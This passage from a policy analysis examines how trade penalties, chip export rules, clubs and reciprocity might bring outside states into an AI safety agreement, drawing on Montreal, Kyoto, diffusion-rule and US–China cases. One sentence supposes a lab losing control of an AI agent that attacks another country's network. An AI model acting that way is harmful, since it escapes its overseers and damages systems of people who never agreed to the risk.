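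| Kyoto Protocol | Fossil fuels | Almost none | Fairly easy from fuel statistics | Little change in the US or Canada | US never; Canada left 10 years after ratifying |

Outsiders moved fastest under the Montreal Protocol, which combined a trade penalty, money and a cheap substitute for the banned product. Six cases are too few to show which of these was essential. What a state has to give up may matter more than anything else in the table. Under pressure, China published export rules and many states passed banking laws, but no penalty has persuaded India, Pakistan or Israel to give up nuclear weapons. If a government believes that advanced AI is as important to its survival as those weapons, losing access to chips may not persuade it to join an agreement.

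The table also makes treaties with closed membership look more successful than they were. Most countries could not have joined the Financial Action Task Force however well they behaved, and China's application to the Missile Technology Control Regime failed. For these two regimes, a state's laws and exports are the only fair measure of whether pressure worked.

### What carries over to AI

The bribery cases suggest that a government can influence foreign AI companies even if their home states have not signed an agreement. The EU's power to fine American and Chinese developers is similar to American prosecutors' power over foreign companies. If Brewster is right, other governments will accept such fines more readily when a treaty has first established that the conduct is wrong. But the cases also lend some support to the MIRI team's fear that companies outside an agreement would undercut those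 inside it.

An AI agreement would have much less time to bring in outsiders than earlier regimes had. China took four years to join the Montreal Protocol, about as long as the period from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to December 2026. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force. An AI agreement that moved this slowly would bring in outsiders after the systems it was written for had become obsolete. Blacklists and trade measures can take effect sooner than ratification, so they may suit AI better, provided that members can update the rules without negotiating a new treaty each time.

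Checking compliance would be harder than it was for CFCs. Governments can monitor large data centres, but Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which computation to count. Some would count only the initial training, while others would include later improvements and the computation used to run the model. A state could stay within a limit on initial training and still make its system more capable afterwards.

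The weapons treaties also show that a determined state can hide a programme for a long time. Wasil and colleagues recount that, under a treaty with no inspections, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. An opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, although Iran belonged to a treaty that did have inspections. The United States rejected a plan to verify the biological weapons ban, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and McBride and Thierer expect similar resistance to inspections of AI models.

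Governments may also find it harder to agree that AI is dangerous. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, and their measurements helped persuade governments to accept the cost of a ban. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so scientists have no equivalent measurement of it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti suggests designing tests that policymakers could not easily dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables people without expertise to make a biological weapon. A clear result might be more likely than a tariff to bring a doubtful government into an agreement.

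The greatest difference between these regimes and an AI safety treaty is who the outsiders are. The United States helped to found the ozone, missile, bribery and banking regimes, and it applied much of the pressure on states that stayed out. When the United States itself stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, nobody put comparable pressure on it. If it stayed out of an AI safety treaty, the members would lack the enforcer that those four regimes relied on. France and China eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but on terms that recognised the weapons they already had. The United States and China might accept an AI treaty on similar terms, keeping the systems they have built while other states promise not to build their own. Governments that already complain about rules written without them would have good reason to refuse such a treaty.

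## Whether retaliation and reciprocity bring outsiders in or drive them away

Two states that distrust each other can still cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players repeatedly face the same temptation to cheat. This helps explain how the United States and China might hold each other to a promise about AI, but it is much less useful for recruiting the many smaller states outside an agreement.

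### Restraint that depends on the other side

In each round, two states decide whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. A state that presses ahead while the other holds back gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, both would press ahead and get 1 each.

Suppose instead that the rounds continue indefinitely and that one breach ends cooperation for good. Let d be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint holds if

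3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5.

If the other state takes one round longer to detect the breach, the cheat collects 5 twice. The condition is then

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 5d + d²/(1 − d),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4d², so d must be at least about 0.71. A cheat that could count on four profitable rounds would raise the threshold to 0.84.

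The value of d depends on a government's patience and the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a 40% chance that one side will have an unbeatable lead by then, ending the contest. Its d is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That is high enough to sustain restraint if breaches are detected at once, but not if detection takes a round longer. Fast progress in AI therefore makes reciprocity fragile even between patient governments.

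Much of the technical work on verification is meant to shorten that delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concentrates on detection because it assumes that states can deter a breach by retaliating if they can detect it. One proposal is to examine a random sample of finished AI chips, perhaps one in a thousand, for tampering. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. In the example, restraint holds when d is at least 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability that inspectors catch a continuing breach after each round. With q at 0.63, the threshold is about 0.61.

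If punishment is permanent, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in one round out of twenty, cooperation will last twenty rounds on average, even though nobody cheats. The states could instead agree to suspend cooperation for a few rounds and then resume it. A cheat gains 2 in the round of the breach and loses 2 in each round of the suspension, so a two-round suspension is enough to deter cheating if d + d² ≥ 1, or d of at least about 0.62. A three-round suspension lowers this threshold to about 0.54. One round is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

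### Why pressure moves to chips, markets and models

When there are only two states, one can punish the other for cheating by ending its own restraint, because the cheat is the only other state harmed. In the twenty-state example, if the four members dropped their safety measure to punish one outsider, the other fifteen outsiders would also lose 4 each, and the members would lose 0.5 each. A government that wants to put pressure on one outsider needs something it can withhold from that state alone, such as chips, customers or access to a model.

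A government that controls chips can ask for almost anything in return for them. It might ask for secure data centres, but it might equally ask for lower tariffs or loyalty against a rival, so a state that gives in may do nothing about safety.

### Chips in return for safeguards

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It governed where advanced American chips could go and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, countries and companies willing to accept certain safety and security measures would get access to the most advanced American models and to the large clusters of chips needed to train them.

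Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains how the rule divided countries into three groups. A small group of close allies faced almost no limits on chip imports. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could import none. Each country in the large middle group could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data-centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and reporting rules, but still could not build the very largest centres in much of the world.

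The diffusion rule resembled the clubs that economists have proposed, since it offered a benefit that could be withheld depending on a state's conduct. Its conditions, as the Carnegie Endowment describes them, covered theft, smuggling and reporting rather than model testing. But secure data centres matter for safety, because one stolen model can put everyone at risk.

The rule did not mention any way for a country to move up into the most favoured group, whatever safeguards it adopted. A club could avoid this flaw. India and Israel complained about being left out of that group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Carnegie Endowment recommended making promotion an explicit part of any deal, partly to counter the impression that the United States meant to shut out the global South permanently.

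Nobody can say whether the bargain would have worked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, about four months after the rule was published, that it would not enforce it, and did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the Bureau as saying that the rule had never been enforced. A government that had begun to secure its data centres in the hope of more chips would have received nothing under the scheme. Later governments have reason to discount a similar offer, because a new president can cancel it.

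The alternative, bargaining with one country at a time, is slow. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie doubts that officials could manage dozens of such negotiations and thousands of licences at once.

### The demand to choose a side

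In the summer of 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. The draft, quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), warned that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to a Chinese one.

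Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send the letter or whether it would change the text first, and there is still no known public confirmation that the letter was sent. In September, Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO* cited reports that Kazakhstan was being asked to choose between the two groups, but Kazakhstan was still in both in late October. Nor is any other government known to have left either group or turned down an invitation because of the letter, and WAICO later gained members.

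The threat may have been too small. The hypothetical hedging state valued American technology at 5, Chinese technology at 3 and both together at 6. If the United States could credibly threaten to cut off all American technology, the state would give up its Chinese suppliers, because it would lose 1 by doing so and 3 if it were cut off. Exclusion from Pax Silica would be a much smaller loss than a full cutoff. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, according to The Jerusalem Post. If these were worth only 0.5 to the state, it would accept exclusion rather than lose 1 by giving up its Chinese suppliers.

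A successful demand could restore some leverage for safety, since the state would no longer have a second supplier. But nothing in the reported draft concerns testing or securing AI systems, so a government could have complied with the letter by leaving WAICO, without doing anything about safety. Reuters describes the American aim as depriving China of resources in the race for the most capable systems.

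### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on advanced chips. Its main aim, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

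If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which one version of Trager and colleagues' scheme would start requiring licenses for training. They would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips for modest projects without triggering the rule, but not enough to train the largest models.

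The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the US government considers likely diversion routes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with the Bureau to enforce them. Recipients with American parent companies don't need a licence if they file the required monthly reports. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

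Belonging to a friendly group did not protect Singapore, which was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration. It faces the same licences as Brazil and Indonesia, which helped to found WAICO. The five countries can improve their position by policing chips more strictly, so the rule works more like a money-laundering blacklist than a club. Malaysia may already be moving that way. At about the time of the rule, its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The announcement seems to have come before the rule, so the minister may have been anticipating American pressure or responding to concerns at home.

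This kind of pressure can also shift smuggling to other countries. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment said that smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States tightened its controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and that it might move next to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Brazil was on the American list eighteen months later.

The rule's benefits for safety are indirect. Data centres will have to identify their customers and those customers' owners, and members of a future treaty could use the same records to find out who is training large models. But the rule lets an American-owned data centre in Malaysia train an untested system, as long as it does not serve a restricted company. The United States was trying to keep computing power from China, and it did not ask any of the five countries to adopt a safety standard.

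The next day, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), and the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that a truce in the tariff war was due to expire in January. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen. Reports of that meeting mention no Chinese countermeasure. James Chen, a political scientist in Taipei quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, thought Beijing would rather wait for Washington's next move unless compelled to respond.

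### Retaliation against those who set standards

Outsiders can also retaliate, though Nordhaus's climate club model assumes they do not. In the twenty-state example, where each member imposed a penalty of 0.25 on each outsider, the club needed eleven members before another state gained by joining. If every outsider responds by imposing 0.25 on each member, a state that joins escapes the members' penalties but incurs the outsiders', so the club needs fifteen members. A single powerful outsider could make the four founders abandon the agreement by imposing a loss of 1 on each, since each gains only 0.5 from it.

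The European Union has faced pressure from one such outsider, the United States. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment listed looser regulation of American technology companies among the concessions the Trump administration might seek in return for chips. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and laws he considered discriminatory. In November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that a deal on steel and aluminium depended on changes to Europe's digital rules.

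The European Commission proposed that same month to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed them. The public evidence that American threats caused the delay is circumstantial. The Commission made its proposal after Trump's threat but five days before Lutnick's visit, and the American complaints were mainly about taxes, competition law and the rules for online platforms. European companies had their own reasons to want a delay, and Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI were among those that asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

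The choice of which duties to postpone also suggests that American pressure did not drive the delay. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, but they took effect on schedule in August 2025. If the Commission had been trying to satisfy the United States, it would have had more reason to delay those duties than the ones it postponed. American pressure may still have strengthened the Europeans who already wanted a delay. Records of the Commission's internal discussions could show how much it mattered.

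The threats also weaken the idea that foreign standards reach outsiders through the market. Despite the size of its market, the EU is vulnerable to a government that can hurt its trade in steel, cars or chips. If EU officials expect a penalty for every strict rule, they may write weaker rules, which would also weaken safeguards for people in outside states. The government making the threats wanted fewer obligations for its companies, so its success would have reduced safety duties rather than spread them.

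### What the United States and China have promised each other

The clearest recent example of reciprocity between the United States and China comes from trade. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its measure for a year. The American suspension, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in November, was to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Bureau extended it. Each side could see whether the other had kept its word and could quickly restore its own controls.

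The promises the United States and China have made about AI are much vaguer. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

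The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that by the Shenzhen summit in November, the US and China had agreed only in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

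The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks and keeping AI under human control. As reported, it mentioned neither a specific military promise nor the American chip rule. The White House had not published its own account when the press compared the two sides' versions.

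Bessent's version, if accurate, describes a safety commitment, but it does not meet the conditions for restraint in the repeated game because neither government could easily tell whether the other had broken it. A general who approves a list of targets in three seconds still counts as a human involved in the decision, and an outside inspector could not distinguish that approval from careful judgement. If breaches take many rounds to discover, restraint holds only when d is close to 1. The governments have also not agreed on a consequence for a breach, even a clear one.

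The incident channel might help more, although it involves no punishment. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent that then attacked an American network, a prompt call could stop officials in Washington from treating the accident as an attack by the Chinese state. In the example, cutting false alarms from one round in twenty to one in forty would double the average length of cooperation to forty rounds. But reporting an accident reveals a weakness, so a government may prefer to keep quiet.

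Smaller states have no part in these talks. If the two powers reached an agreement, other governments would receive another set of terms they had not written.

### When an outsider catches up

A member may fear that restraint will let an outsider overtake it, and a withdrawal clause partly addresses this fear. Finke favours letting a member leave an agreement limiting AI training if extraordinary events occur, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. He recommends four months' notice, which is relatively short, since only about 28% of a sample of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less.

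Such a withdrawal clause is of little use to a state that wants to cheat. In the repeated game, a state that gives notice keeps getting 3 until the notice expires and then gets 1, whereas a state that cheats secretly gets 5. An opportunist would rather cheat, so members still need a way to detect cheating. The clause helps a state that is worried about what others might do. Suppose an outsider's progress reduced the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 0.5 for each member. Both members would then prefer to abandon restraint and get 1, and a state that foresaw this might refuse to join an agreement it could not leave.

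The United States has already left one agreement because of states outside it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). When the United States withdrew in 2002, President Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. A withdrawal clause that requires a state to give reasons can also lead to disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

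Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. That treaty is a weak precedent for barring withdrawal, because after a minimum period any party could end it on two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934. Even without an exit clause, members might still be able to withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance of overtaking the members would probably count as such a change.

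A withdrawal clause could also put pressure on the outsider. If an outsider's new data centre made the members want to leave, their threat to end restraint would become credible, and the outsider would risk losing the safety it had gained from their restraint without restraining itself. This pressure would affect only states that had large AI programmes and shared the members' fear of a race. The clause also gives such a state the power to end the agreement. Members could reduce that danger by agreeing to raise their limit on training step by step as the outsider advanced, instead of abandoning the limit altogether.

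### Recruiting members or building a rival group

The measures differ in what the governments behind them wanted.

| Measure | What the government wanted | Safety or political alignment | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Secure data centres and reporting, in return for chips | Both: protection against theft, and ties to US technology | Never enforced |
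| US threats over EU digital rules, from 2025 | Fewer duties on American companies | Neither: commercial advantage | EU postponed some AI duties; link unproven |
| Draft State Department letter, August 2026 | No membership of rival initiatives | Alignment | No state known to have left either group |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | No large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies | Mainly alignment on export controls | In force; response of the five countries unclear |
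| China's threatened countermeasures, November 2026 | Withdrawal of the US chip rule | Neither: access to chips and trade | Rule took effect anyway |
| US–China AI talks, from September 2026 | Mutual warnings and some human control | Safety, in general terms | No defined duties |

None of these measures required a state to join an AI safety agreement. They can show whether governments yield to pressure over technology, but whether similar pressure would lead them to join such an agreement is a guess.

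Some evidence supports the view that pressure makes staying out less attractive. China and the United States suspended controls on each other after each had shown that it could harm the other. If Malaysia's disclosure plan was a response to American pressure, it suggests that a state may change its rules to keep its supply of chips. In both cases, the other side could accept a specific demand or exchange without giving up anything it considered vital.

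The other view, that pressure builds a rival group, rests partly on WAICO. China had proposed the organisation by July 2025 and founded it a year later, before the draft letter became public, which limits how much the recent measures can explain. Earlier American chip controls may have encouraged China to seek partners. But the other founders had their own reasons to join, so their signatures are not good evidence that they were reacting to American pressure.

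Chip purchases provide stronger evidence. In January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American officials began considering sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. A buyer that distrusts a supplier may not come back when the supplier relaxes its terms. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that other countries would also have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking if the United States made its own chips hard to get.

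Both effects can occur in the same country at different times. Suppose American demands leave the hedging state 1.5 worse off, and it has to choose one supplier. American technology is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 to it and Chinese technology is worth 3, so it complies. But if customers driven away by American controls help Chinese companies improve their technology until it is worth 4 to the state, the state switches to Chinese technology. By then it may no longer use American chips, so members of a safety agreement could not put pressure on it by withholding them.
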